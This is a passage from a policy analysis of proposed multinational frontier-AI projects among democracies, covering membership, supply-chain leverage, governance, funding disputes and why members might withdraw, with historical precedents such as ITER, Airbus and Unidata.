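Forethought's plan needs an American government that wants partners and will keep to a treaty even when it becomes inconvenient. Forethought thinks this is more likely if American leaders come to expect that AI will soon improve itself very rapidly, but it doubts they will come to expect this. Leicht assumes a government too erratic to rely on, but not so hostile that it would cut off the chips his coalition needs. His project depends on the government staying within this fairly narrow range, since a friendlier one would make the project unnecessary and a more hostile one could stop it.

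The Fable order in June supports Leicht's distrust, but Washington reversed it within three weeks, so it doesn't look like a sign of settled hostility. Nothing in 2026 has tested whether Washington would sell 3 million chips to a project it disliked. The sharp fall in America's democracy score makes a takeover by some future president easier to imagine, which counts against Forethought's plan more than Leicht's.

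The San Francisco Declaration in November complicates both plans. A secure supply chain is one of the main things the allies could offer Washington in return for votes. At least four of Forethought's eight allied founders (Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea) have now promised to help protect that supply chain, apparently without a share in any joint project. Leicht would like to recruit all four too. Washington evidently wants allies, but it may not have to give them votes to get their help.

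A treaty would help most with presidents who might want more control but wouldn't break an agreement or risk losing Dutch chipmaking machines to get it, which may well describe most presidents. It couldn't do much about a president who was willing to break it, and the allies wouldn't need much protection from one who had no wish to dominate them. The presidency also changes hands, so a cooperative president could sign terms that made it harder for a less cooperative successor to take more control.

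Those terms would have to include the founders' consent, written into the treaty, and preferably a copy of each finished model in every founding country that wanted one. Copies would make theft easier, so Washington would probably resist them. But without either protection, an ally that accepted the ban on outside training would be giving up any frontier lab of its own in exchange for a vote that the United States didn't need.

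## Which other democracies would join, and what would divide them?

The plans that leave out the United States agree on Europe and Canada but on little else. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, keep an invitation open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, and offer looser cooperation to Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) names ten possible members of a jointly run AI company: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, suggests the EU, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland as founders of a joint institution, and doesn't name Australia, Japan or South Korea.

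The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is addressed to "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. It doesn't list these countries. It aims to protect democratic values but doesn't require members to be democracies, and the United Arab Emirates could plausibly meet its definition of a bridge power. V-Dem classifies Singapore, which Tan and colleagues include, as an electoral autocracy.

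The lists differ mainly because the plans use different criteria for membership. Petropoulos and colleagues pick partners from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which Canada has joined. South Korea has since joined part of the programme, so it might now qualify too. Tan and colleagues look for countries with a capable lab or company. Leicht considers how much each government depends on Washington, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their American security guarantees. Australia is an odd choice for the core by that test, because it is counting on the United States for nuclear-powered submarines. Leicht doesn't explain why it would resist pressure that Britain couldn't.

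### What each candidate would bring

A dagger marks a contribution that no other candidate could replace within four years. These are rough judgements, and they assume that the United States is not a member.

| Candidate | Money | Talent | Energy and sites | Chip equipment and materials | Memory chips | State capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | By far the most † | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, universities | French and Finnish nuclear power; Nordic and Iberian renewables | ASML's lithography machines † | Little | Large budgets, slow decisions |
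| Canada | Modest | Cohere and the Mila institute | Hydropower and land | Raw materials | Little | An AI safety institute |
| Australia | Modest | Some researchers | Sun, wind and land | Raw materials | None | Experience with large mining and energy projects |
| Britain | Substantial | London's AI researchers | Some former industrial sites | Chip design | None | A government AI institute with strong technical staff |
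| Japan | Substantial | Sakana AI and large companies | Some nuclear power | Specialist chemicals and machines † | Some | Long experience of industrial policy |
| South Korea | Modest | Several model developers | Some nuclear power | Some | Samsung and SK Hynix † | A state-led AI programme |

None of the other democracies would bring much computing power. Abecassis and colleagues use an October 2025 count by Epoch AI, in which the United States has the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the other six G7 countries have 79,000 between them.

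Leicht wants to use the members' contributions to the chip supply chain as a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the project, the members would withhold the machines, raw materials and memory that Nvidia's suppliers need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. Leicht considers this more promising than Europe's usual threats over ASML because every member would back it and it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as the US government. The demand would also be modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling chips.

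Without South Korea, though, the shield would take effect slowly. A chip factory with ASML machines can run for some time without new ones, although it would need spare parts and servicing. Every AI chip needs its own memory, so a halt to Korean deliveries would hurt Nvidia much sooner. The American company Micron also makes this memory, but it couldn't quickly replace both Korean suppliers.

### Starting small

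Leicht would rather do without a hesitant government than have it join and then leave. The members would plan the project around what each supplies. If Britain hosted a fifth of the data centres and left after two years, the others would have to find new sites, power and perhaps chips when all three were scarcer. If Britain had never joined, they would have built elsewhere from the start. A departure would also show the remaining governments that leaving was possible. Leicht would let hesitant countries join later on less favourable terms.

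This argument is strongest for sites and annual payments. It is weaker for researchers, because a British engineer can take a job in Paris whether or not the British government joins. Without Britain, the project would lack British money and Britain's experience of bringing technical people into government. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the British AI institute cut through red tape quickly, while the EU's AI Office struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff. The project could copy the British approach, and Leicht already wants to model the teams linking the project to member governments on the taskforce that became the institute.

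South Korea's absence would hurt the project more, but probably less than the table suggests. The project could still buy Nvidia chips containing Korean memory, so it would lose only the ability to threaten to cut off Korean memory supplies. Even as a member, South Korea would be unlikely to carry out that threat, because it would have to stop its own companies from supplying one of their most important customers, and because it relies on American troops to deter North Korea.

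Some countries could join as partial members. Under Petropoulos and colleagues' plan, full members would vote and use the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay much less and work only on projects with lower security requirements. Japan could supply researchers and test safer models on those terms without openly choosing between Brussels and Washington. But it would have little reason to join the coercion shield, so its partial membership would not make the project's chip supply safer.

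Tan and colleagues want to start even smaller, with "four labs, not twenty". They think ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing time, using existing open models. This would be a cheap test of whether engineers from different labs work well together, but it would reveal little about whether their governments do, since the governments would have hardly anything to disagree about.

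### Data centres and jobs

The governments would have a lot to disagree about once the project started building. A host country gets jobs, tax revenue and physical control of the chips, but also a heavier load on its power grid. Leicht expects difficult negotiations over where to base the project and would spread it across several cities. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer main sites than member countries, because researchers need enough colleagues nearby. Some parliaments would therefore have to vote for facilities in other countries.

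In December 2003, the partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, disagreed over where to build it. The EU, China and Russia supported a French site, while Japan, South Korea and the United States supported a Japanese one. They settled on France in June 2005, after the EU offered Japan extra contracts, extra staff posts and support for a Japanese director-general. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht guessed that six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the AI project's cost. At that rate, an 18-month dispute like ITER's would add at least $300 billion.

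ITER's partners had no competitors, so they could take their time choosing a site. Governments can decide faster when they have to. In 2017, Amsterdam and Milan tied in the vote to host the EU's medicines agency after Brexit, and ministers drew lots the same day.

Airbus gives every major partner some of the work by making wings in Britain and much of the fuselage in Germany. Training a model is harder to divide, because the chips work best close together. Tan and colleagues suggest that members train the basic model together. A Spanish or Japanese AI company, for example, would then adapt it and run it in local data centres. Every country would get something to host, although the most prestigious work would still happen in a few places.

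### What would happen to Mistral?

Leicht proposes buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere and absorbing their staff, with little regard for the companies' current organisation. He argues that leading researchers see these companies as failed players and wouldn't join a project that merely continued them. Tan and colleagues would instead let Mistral represent France and Cohere represent Canada inside the joint company.

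Mistral's owners may not want to sell. In September 2025, ASML led a $2 billion investment that valued Mistral at $14 billion, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*. At that price, buying Mistral would take more than half of the $25 billion that Leicht sets aside for acquisitions. The project would also be negotiating with ASML, the company it relies on most for its coercion shield.

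The French government would have its own objections. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, has as its main selling point that it isn't American, and the government would have to explain why it should be absorbed into an organisation to which Germany contributes more money than France does. European governments already worry about losing publicly supported companies. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo, a Finnish company that had used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it.

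Companies can sometimes form partnerships across borders without a treaty. In April 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Schwarz Group, a German retailer and major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million in financing, Goldman reports. Cohere had struggled to keep up with the American labs, so a partner with money was attractive. The deal is the best evidence from 2026 that Canadian and German AI companies can combine, but $600 million is about 0.1% of what Leicht's project would cost. Mistral is in a stronger position than Cohere and has less reason to give up its independence.

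### Who would be in charge?

Leicht proposes appointing about seven founders from different member countries, chosen for their research judgement. Each government would also name a senior official to deal with the project. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead give one executive director the power to appoint and dismiss the other directors. This would make decisions faster, but the director's nationality would matter much more.

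Airbus's history suggests that a joint project should have a single leader. When its French, German and Spanish owners merged in 2000 to form EADS, the new company had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair. Rivalry between the French and German camps became public in 2006, as the A380 airliner fell about two years behind schedule. German and French engineers had used incompatible versions of their design software, so wiring made in Hamburg didn't fit the aircraft in Toulouse. France and Germany abolished the paired posts in 2007.

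Airbus survived a two-year delay caused by incompatible software because airlines still wanted its other planes. A frontier lab delayed that long would have fallen too far behind to catch up. Tan and colleagues sensibly oppose permanent national quotas. Leicht's seven founders would come close to a quota, since a government that had paid $60 billion would probably insist that one of them be its citizen.

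### Open or closed weights

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models so that customers can inspect them and run them on their own machines. In a column reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, the proposed "Airbus for AI" would also train open-source models. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep some models closed and license them to trusted companies, while Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing but leave the decision to the founders.

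If the founders were left to decide how to share the models, they would have that argument only after they had paid. Finance ministries would want income from licences, defence ministries would want secrecy, and small countries might want open weights in case the larger members ever cut off their access. The members could release each model once it was about a year old, which would satisfy many universities and companies but wouldn't reassure a government that feared losing access to the newest model.

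The negotiations over the EU's AI Act show how a national company can influence its government's view. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed the binding rules that the European Parliament wanted for general-purpose models. France was concerned for its own company Mistral, which had lobbied against the rules. The final law kept binding rules but exempted many open models from some of them. Less than three months after negotiators reached a deal, Mistral launched its most capable model, with closed weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. A government may defend its national company's position on openness and then see the company change that position.

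### Military use and safety

Leicht describes the finished lab as a "vital defence contractor", and Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits. The Centre for Future Generations' plan puts more weight on trustworthy AI, cybersecurity and problems such as climate change. Four EU members are outside NATO, and their voters might accept the project if it is presented in this way but not if it is presented as military.

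European governments have disagreed over exports of weapons they build together. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The ban held up deliveries by British and French companies whose aircraft and missiles contained German parts. France and Germany agreed a year later that neither would normally block the other's exports if its own parts made up less than 20% of their value.

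Every member's money and data would have gone into the same model weights, so no part of the model would be separately German, and a government that objected to a military use could claim a share in the whole model. The members could instead let each country decide how its own armed forces used its copy, except for a short list of prohibited uses. Germany would then have to accept that France might use the jointly funded model in ways the German parliament would never approve.

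Safety rules would cause similar trouble, because a strict rule can delay a model that some members urgently want. Petropoulos and colleagues propose deciding in advance which capabilities would trigger tighter security or closer oversight. This should help, since governments find it easier to agree on a limit before they know whose plans it will disrupt. But they would still argue over whether a particular model had crossed the limit.

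### The price of entry

Britain's attempt to join SAFE, an EU defence fund, shows that allies can agree on almost everything except the price. SAFE lends EU governments up to €150 billion at favourable rates to buy defence equipment. At least 65% of that equipment must come from inside the bloc, so British companies can supply up to 35% without Britain joining. Membership would have let them compete for a larger share.

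The European Commission asked Britain for €4–6.5 billion, plus an administrative fee of €150–250 million, for access to an EU defence programme, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Αμυντικό ρήγμα Λονδίνου–Βρυξελλών*. France reportedly took the hardest line on money, while some other governments preferred a softer one. The Commission later lowered its request to €2 billion, but Britain was considering about €75 million, according to press reports summarised in Mail.ru's *Лондон решил вернуться к переговорам о военном фонде ЕС*. The talks failed in November 2025. Britain's minister for EU relations said the country would sign only agreements that gave value for money, TRT World's *UK fails to secure access to EU defence programme after talks collapse* reported.

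Canada reached a deal within days, reportedly for an entry fee of about €10 million. The EU asked for more from Britain, probably because Britain has a large arms industry close to the EU's own and could have taken many contracts from French companies, while Canada was much less of a competitor. Members of a joint AI project could have the same perverse incentive to demand the most from applicants whose companies would contribute the most.

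A year later Britain was still outside SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme. The EU opened a second round of loans to its member states, worth €21.3 billion, on 29 October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU's €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). Four days later Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said there was no agreement yet on British participation. Britain's defence secretary said Britain would consider a planned successor fund once the terms were known (Report, *EU, UK yet to agree on London's participation in SAFE*, 2026).

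Relations were otherwise good. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), from a summit on 20 November, affirms the two sides' shared belief in democracy, the rule of law and human rights. WAM's *Britain, EU agree to launch a digital partnership* (2026) reports that they also agreed to launch a digital partnership that covers AI. The News' *EU–UK Summit* (2026) describes further deals on food standards and carbon markets, but says that British access to the EU's "Made in Europe" industrial schemes still depends on how closely Britain follows EU rules. Britain and the EU have more in common politically than most governments do, but their shared values didn't help them agree on a fee.

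If the members of Leicht's wider group paid in proportion to GDP, Britain would owe about $56 billion, more than seven times the highest price it refused to pay for SAFE. The comparison is a little unfair, because SAFE offered Britain a chance to win other countries' contracts, whereas the AI project would give it part ownership, votes and a model. But those benefits would also give the founders more to bargain over. They could avoid much of that bargaining by publishing a formula for contributions before any country applied. CERN, for example, sets contributions in proportion to the size of members' economies.

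### The EU is not one member

Leicht counts the EU as a single member, but its governments' finances differ widely. SAFE, the EU's defense loan program, provisionally allocated almost $51 billion to Poland, $19.3 billion to Romania, and $18.7 billion each to France and Hungary, TRT World reported. Germany didn't apply, since it can borrow cheaply on its own. A common European loan for AI would divide them in the same way. France, with public debt well above its annual GDP, would gain from borrowing jointly, while Germany's good credit would be used to lower the others' borrowing costs.

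France and Germany differ as much on energy policy. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. That year the two governments argued for months over whether France could subsidise its existing nuclear plants, which Germany feared would give French industry cheaper power. Large data centres would revive the argument, because France could offer them steady electricity and Germany would pay the largest share of the bill. Poland would have much more to fear than France from an angry US government, because it depends on American troops to deter Russia, while France has its own nuclear weapons.

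Leicht accuses the European Commission of watering down good ideas, including the gigafactories and its frontier AI initiative, which aims to bring Europe's leading developers together. He blames the Commission's habit of looking for a cheaper compromise. Another likely cause is that the Commission has to offer something to many governments, which is easier with seven medium-sized sites than with one very large one.

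To avoid some of these problems, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest making their institution a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership that can include companies and non-EU countries. The Council can create one by a qualified majority, so neither France nor Germany could veto it alone.

Germany or France could still refuse to pay. In a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, Germany's share would be about $100 billion and France's about $66 billion. If Germany stayed out, every other member's share would rise by a quarter, and the project would lose the political support of the company that makes the mirrors for ASML's machines. If France stayed out, the other members' shares would rise by about 15%, and the project would lose Mistral and Europe's largest supply of nuclear power. The two governments have already quarrelled over which country's company should lead their joint fighter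 aircraft project. A similar quarrel over the AI lab could stop the project before Canada or Australia had paid anything.

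## Why would a member leave midway, and what would follow?

Once the project is under way, each government has to keep deciding whether to go on paying. A government gains by staying as long as

p × v − r > o

where v is what the finished model would be worth to it, p is the chance it gives the project of succeeding, r is what it still has to pay, and o is what it would get by leaving. A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving.

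An outside power can upset this balance by making one member a better offer, which raises o. A new government or an angrier public may value the model less, which lowers v. Disappointing results lower p, and delays raise r. A government will often leave for more than one of these reasons, because a generous American offer is most tempting to a finance minister who already doubts the project.

### A better offer from Washington

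In political science, a wedge strategy is an attempt to prevent, weaken or break up a hostile alliance. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the most effective ones rely on selective accommodation, in which the divider makes concessions to one country to detach it from the others. In 1939 Germany gave Stalin territory in Eastern Europe, which kept the Soviet Union from siding with Britain and France. Crawford thinks rewards work better than threats, especially when the divider asks for little and wants the target to keep doing what it already does.

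Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputed this in 2013. He agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards, but says they turn to coercion when an alliance seriously threatens them and they lack "reward power", the ability to give the target something it badly wants. He thinks coercion can work too. In the 1950s the United States kept up its embargo on China, so China had to ask for help from the Soviet Union, which was struggling to meet its own needs. The resulting friction contributed to the later split between the two countries.

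*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, 2022) compares nine attempts to divide allies. Only two clearly succeeded, Russia's with Turkey and America's with Egypt in the 1970s, and in both the divider was offering rewards by the end. Five failed after the divider had resorted to threats or subversion, and in three of those the target moved closer to its allies. China's pressure on Australia, for example, was followed by Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States. Rewards can fail too, as they did when Russia tried them first with Germany. Nine cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that Washington would be more likely to draw a member away with rewards than with threats.

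Leicht gives the example of the United States offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He picks Britain because it seems the ally most likely to satisfy Washington on security. Crawford's conditions fit this case well. Washington would be asking Britain to stop paying for one project and keep the alliance it already has. Washington also has plenty of reward power. The other members could offer Britain a discount or more of the jobs, but only Washington can exempt it from American export controls, and Washington would give up very little by doing so. Britain would also save the unpaid part of its share, about $56 billion at the start.

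Such an offer would work best before Britain joined, when Britain could accept it without changing course. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that few people in Washington would take the project seriously at first, so the best offers might come only once it seemed to be working. By then Britain would have less left to pay and more reason to expect a good model, so Washington would have to offer more.

### What happened to the British technology deal

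Britain has already had an offer somewhat like the one Leicht imagines. In September 2025 it signed the Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, which covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) put the deal's value at $40 billion. According to TRT World, the agreement was non-binding and meant to encourage mostly private investment.

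Three months later the United States stopped implementing its technology deal with Britain. American officials were unhappy with Britain's digital regulation and food standards. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*. The British government said the Americans wanted concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). OpenAI also pulled back from its planned British data centres, citing copyright rules and energy prices, Leicht says in the interview.

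The White House could therefore add conditions after signing, and it couldn't guarantee investments that private companies had yet to make. In *The Power to Divide* (2022), Crawford argues that wedge strategies work best when the concessions offered are credible. A British government that remembered December 2025 should treat another such offer as worth much less than advertised.

But Britain responded to the suspension by saying it hoped to resume work as quickly as possible. It had favourable trade terms to protect. Two weeks before the suspension, ministers said in UK Parliament's *UK-US Trade* (2025) that Britain was the only country with a preferential 25% American tariff on steel and aluminium, and that its cars faced a special rate of 10%. A country can find it hard to refuse even an unreliable offer if refusing might mean losing benefits it already has.

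Japan and South Korea signed their own technology deals with Washington in October 2025. Japan had also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. Much of Japan's money would be loans and guarantees, but its pledge is larger than the budget of Leicht's project, which suggests how much an ally will do to stay on good terms with Washington. South Korea's tariff deal soon proved unreliable too. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods again because South Korea's parliament hadn't yet passed the law needed to carry out the deal.

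Membership could also conflict with Pax Silica, the American-led initiative whose signatories have undertaken to protect the supply chains for advanced AI. Leicht's "coercion shield" would require members to disrupt those supply chains if Washington blocked their chips. Australia has signed Pax Silica, so if it joined the project, it might have to break one of the two commitments. Pax Silica therefore gives each signatory one more thing to lose by joining a joint frontier project. It is probably not a wedge strategy, because it seems to be aimed at China and no such project exists for it to divide.

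Access to restricted models may be the easiest reward for Washington to offer. Leicht expects that allied companies wanting models as sensitive as Mythos would have to meet American security standards, including on their ties to China. He thinks narrow exemptions for trusted allies are fairly easy to obtain. Washington could give British banks a better cyber-defence model within weeks, while the joint project would need about two years to produce one. But Washington could withdraw the model just as quickly, as events in June showed.

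Threats from the United States could backfire. Trump's tariffs and talk of annexation helped push Canada towards Europe, and Leicht cites Canada as proof of how fast a relationship with Washington can deteriorate. The more the United States relies on threats, the easier it will be for the other members to keep a hesitant one.

### Elections and public opinion

If the project started in early 2027, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Italy would all hold national elections within its first four years. France would be first, with a presidential election in April 2027. The National Rally, one of the strongest contenders, has long campaigned to reduce what France pays into the EU budget, and might also want to reduce France's $66 billion share of the project.

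Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that a change of government makes democracies little more likely to abandon an alliance, which is reassuring here. But Germany's share of the AI project would be about $300 per resident every year, and an opposition party could easily name other uses for the money.

Voters in the likely member countries are already uneasy about AI. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Italians and Australians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Leicht considers Australia a likely founder and expects South Korea to stay out.

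The survey doesn't show how many people would oppose a public project. Some who worry about AI might prefer one that their own government controlled. Leicht hopes so, because the project wouldn't depend on addictive consumer products or on replacing workers quickly, which people might blame on American companies. He also admits that voters may not want to pay to reach the frontier if frontier AI frightens them. His hope seems optimistic, because if the project succeeded, its members would want their companies to use the model, which would then threaten jobs much as an American one does.

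Data centres give people a more local reason to object. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, the council approved a very large data centre for Meta in December 2021. A party that opposed it won the local election three months later, and Meta gave up the plan that summer. One town can't take the Netherlands out of an international project, but if several towns rejected data centres, the Dutch government could be unable to host what it had promised.

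A new government could reduce its role in the project without formally leaving. It could delay a payment, cut its contribution by a fifth or stop approving sites, while saying that it still supported the project. The other members would have to cover any shortfall.

### Losing faith in the project

A technical disappointment would affect every member, whereas an American offer can be aimed at just one. Leicht expects the project's first model to be rudimentary and some months behind the frontier. Governments would already have spent a great deal on it, and their citizens could probably buy something better from an American company. If an American company released a much stronger model in the same month, every member's finance ministry would have to ask whether the project could still catch up.

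Finance ministries will probably lose faith in the project first. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay for its share at present, because the project has no clear way to earn the money back. Even if a digital minister can describe a late model as a step forward, the finance minister has to borrow for the next instalment. Companies have lost faith in similar circumstances. Leicht points out that xAI, which was already close to the frontier, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

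This may be the most dangerous of the three causes, because there would be no satisfied majority to persuade the doubters to stay. It would also be the best justified, because if the project had little chance of succeeding, leaving would save money that the remaining members would otherwise waste.

### How one exit could cause others

Suppose five members, A to E, share a cost of 500 equally, so each pays 100. They are certain that the project will succeed, and they value the result at 110, 120, 130, 160 and 200 respectively. All five gain, so the coalition is stable as long as nobody makes them an offer.

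Then Washington offers A something worth slightly more than 10, and A leaves. The other four would have to pay 125 each, which is more than the project is worth to B, so B leaves too. Each remaining member's share rises to about 167, and C and D leave. E would have to pay all 500 for a project worth 200 to it, so the project ends.

Now suppose the members have already spent 250 and can't get it back. If A leaves, the other four owe 62.5 each, and all of them stay. Even if B and C left as well, D and E would owe 125 each and would still gain by finishing.

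The table shows how much harder it is to persuade each member to leave once half the money has been spent. In the last two columns, success is no longer certain, and the figures show how low a member's estimate of the chance of success could fall before it left without any offer.

| Member | Value of success | Offer needed at the start | Offer needed halfway | Lowest acceptable chance of success at the start | Lowest acceptable chance halfway |
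|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 10 | 60 | 91% | 45% |
| B | 120 | 20 | 70 | 83% | 42% |
| C | 130 | 30 | 80 | 77% | 38% |
| D | 160 | 60 | 110 | 63% | 31% |
| E | 200 | 100 | 150 | 50% | 25% |

The collapse at the start depends partly on the rule that everyone pays the same. After A leaves, the other four still value the project at 610 in total, more than it costs. They could keep it going if D and E paid more and B paid less, but they would have to agree on this before B left. Once B leaves, the remaining three value the project at only 490, which is less than it costs, so no division of the cost can save it.

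The halfway figures depend on members being unable to recover what they have spent, which is doubtful for a project that spends over half its budget on chips and data centres. While chips are scarce, governments could rent them out or sell them. Equipment that holds its value makes the project less risky, but it also makes closing the project early more attractive. If closing at the halfway point returned 125 to the five members, each would give up 25 by continuing, on top of the 50 it still owed. A would then want to close the project if it thought the chance of success was below 68%, instead of 45%.

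Member A could also use an American offer to bargain with its partners. If A's exit at the start would end the project, the other four would lose a combined 210, so they could pay A much more than the 10 Washington offers and still be better off. If A left halfway through, they would lose only 50 in total. A hesitant member therefore has the most leverage early on, and might threaten to leave even if it wants to stay.

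Governments often threaten to leave international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that, by some calculations, states don't carry out about 90% of these threats. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and withdrew the threat after negotiating lower costs for the United States. If the AI project gave one member a discount in response to such a threat, the others would have a good reason to threaten to leave too.

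### What the others couldn't replace

The example treats members as interchangeable sources of money. Larger members could probably cover Australia's $39 billion if they wanted the model badly enough, but some contributions would be much harder to replace.

If Canada hosted a fifth of the project's 3 million chips, it would have 600,000, which would cost $55–60 billion with their buildings by Leicht's figures. The chips would be on Canadian soil and connected to the Canadian grid, even if a treaty said they belonged to all the members. The other members could buy replacements only if Nvidia had chips to spare and the US government let it sell them. Losing Canada would therefore do the most damage after the data centres had opened.

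A Dutch exit would do more damage before then, because the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the machines that the coercion shield depends on. The Netherlands could also defect without leaving, by paying in full every year but refusing to stop ASML's exports when its partners asked. This would matter less once most of the chips had arrived, though the project would still need replacements and newer chips.

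Secrets are the only contribution that both the project and a departing member would keep. The former member's officials would still know how the project trained its models and how long it could survive without new chips. If the member had left for an American offer, the US government would probably ask them for that information. The project could change its passwords and move its staff, but the former member would still know about weaknesses such as having only six months of spare parts.

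A departing member's copy of the model weights would lose value quickly, because newer models would soon overtake it. But it might still be very useful to that country's armed forces or to anyone who stole it, and the project would no longer have any say over its security.

### Do exits usually spread?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' and when their relative power was declining. Populism and nationalism contributed to some withdrawals but were not consistently linked to them. For the AI project, this suggests watching for a government that keeps losing arguments about what the model is for, whichever party is in power.

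The evidence on whether exits spread is mixed. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) describe contagion as one of the main drivers of withdrawal identified in their earlier research. In a 2026 brief, they write that contagion is not the norm, and that withdrawals tend to cluster during geopolitical turmoil or when one country leaves several organisations at once. Both could be true if one exit makes another more likely but most countries that leave still do so alone.

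Whether others follow also depends on how the first country to leave fares. The 2024 article cites research showing that support for European integration grew in other EU countries as they watched Britain's long and difficult exit. A member that left the AI project for an American offer could have a much easier time, because Washington would want the other members to envy it. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that a country that leaves should lose some of the trust of other governments and markets. If Britain left the AI project for such an offer, the EU would probably trust it less, but the US might trust it more.

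Most organisations survive a member's exit. In the 2024 study of 532 organisations, only about 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death at any later date, and an average member's exit had no clear effect on the risk of death. A founding member's exit seems to have been more dangerous, multiplying the risk of death in the following year by an estimated factor of about five, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 20. This result probably rests on a few deaths, because organisations died in only 0.7% of the years observed and founders left just 74 times.

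The study also links the exit of economically powerful members to an organisation's survival, but this is weak evidence that the coalition would survive if Germany left. There were 100 such exits, and at the usual death rate one would expect less than one death in the year after them, so seeing no deaths would prove very little.

A joint frontier project would be an unusual organisation because it would be young, small and, at first, made up only of founding members. Earlier research summarised in the 2024 article found that youth and small size both make an organisation more likely to die. If the EU counted as one member, a coalition with Canada and Australia would have only three, and the study counts an organisation as dead once it has fewer than three. Many organisations can lose a member's contribution and carry on with a smaller programme, but a lab that did so might finish its model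 a year late, when the model was no longer at the frontier.

In about half of all withdrawals from international organizations, the country eventually returns. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under President Reagan and returned about two decades later, in 2003. UNESCO could wait that long, but an AI lab that lost a fifth of its chips would need them back within months.

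## What happened when members left earlier joint projects?

Few of the organisations that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted were trying to build anything. A joint frontier project would have to build something very difficult before its rivals moved further ahead, so the closer precedents are the projects in which governments worked together on computers, bombs, aircraft, reactors and satellites.

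### Unidata and the American alternative

France started to subsidise its computer industry for reasons much like Leicht's. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought control of Bull, France's leading computer maker. Around the same time, the US government refused to license the export of American computers that French nuclear scientists wanted, because the machines could have helped France to build a hydrogen bomb. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 by launching the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry, and setting up a company called CII. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), an archival study, the government hoped that CII would run as an ordinary business, but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

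CII was too small to compete with IBM, so in 1973 it formed Unidata with Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. The three companies would sell one range of compatible computers, and each would build some of the models. In May 1975, just after Unidata launched its first machines, France approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull. Honeywell Bull was the old Bull, by then owned by another American company, Honeywell. Time magazine reported that France had abandoned the "chimera" of a home-grown industry after nearly nine years. Siemens and Philips gave up on Unidata within months.

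Several things had turned France against Unidata. President Pompidou, whose government had backed it, died in 1974, and his successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was less keen on state-led industrial projects. One of CII's main shareholders competed with Siemens in other markets and lobbied against the partnership. The American computer scientist Herb Grosch, in his column *Herb Grosch meint*, also blamed the economic slump and Siemens's dominance of the venture. Jacques Stern, who later ran Bull, recalled using his influence against Unidata, which he considered a mad idea from people who knew nothing about running a company.

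Giscard had been Pompidou's finance minister and drew on much the same voters. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that democracies seldom abandon alliances even when a new leader depends on different supporters, so this exit would have been unexpected given their result. This one case doesn't refute their statistical finding, but a computer subsidy was evidently easier to drop than a military alliance.

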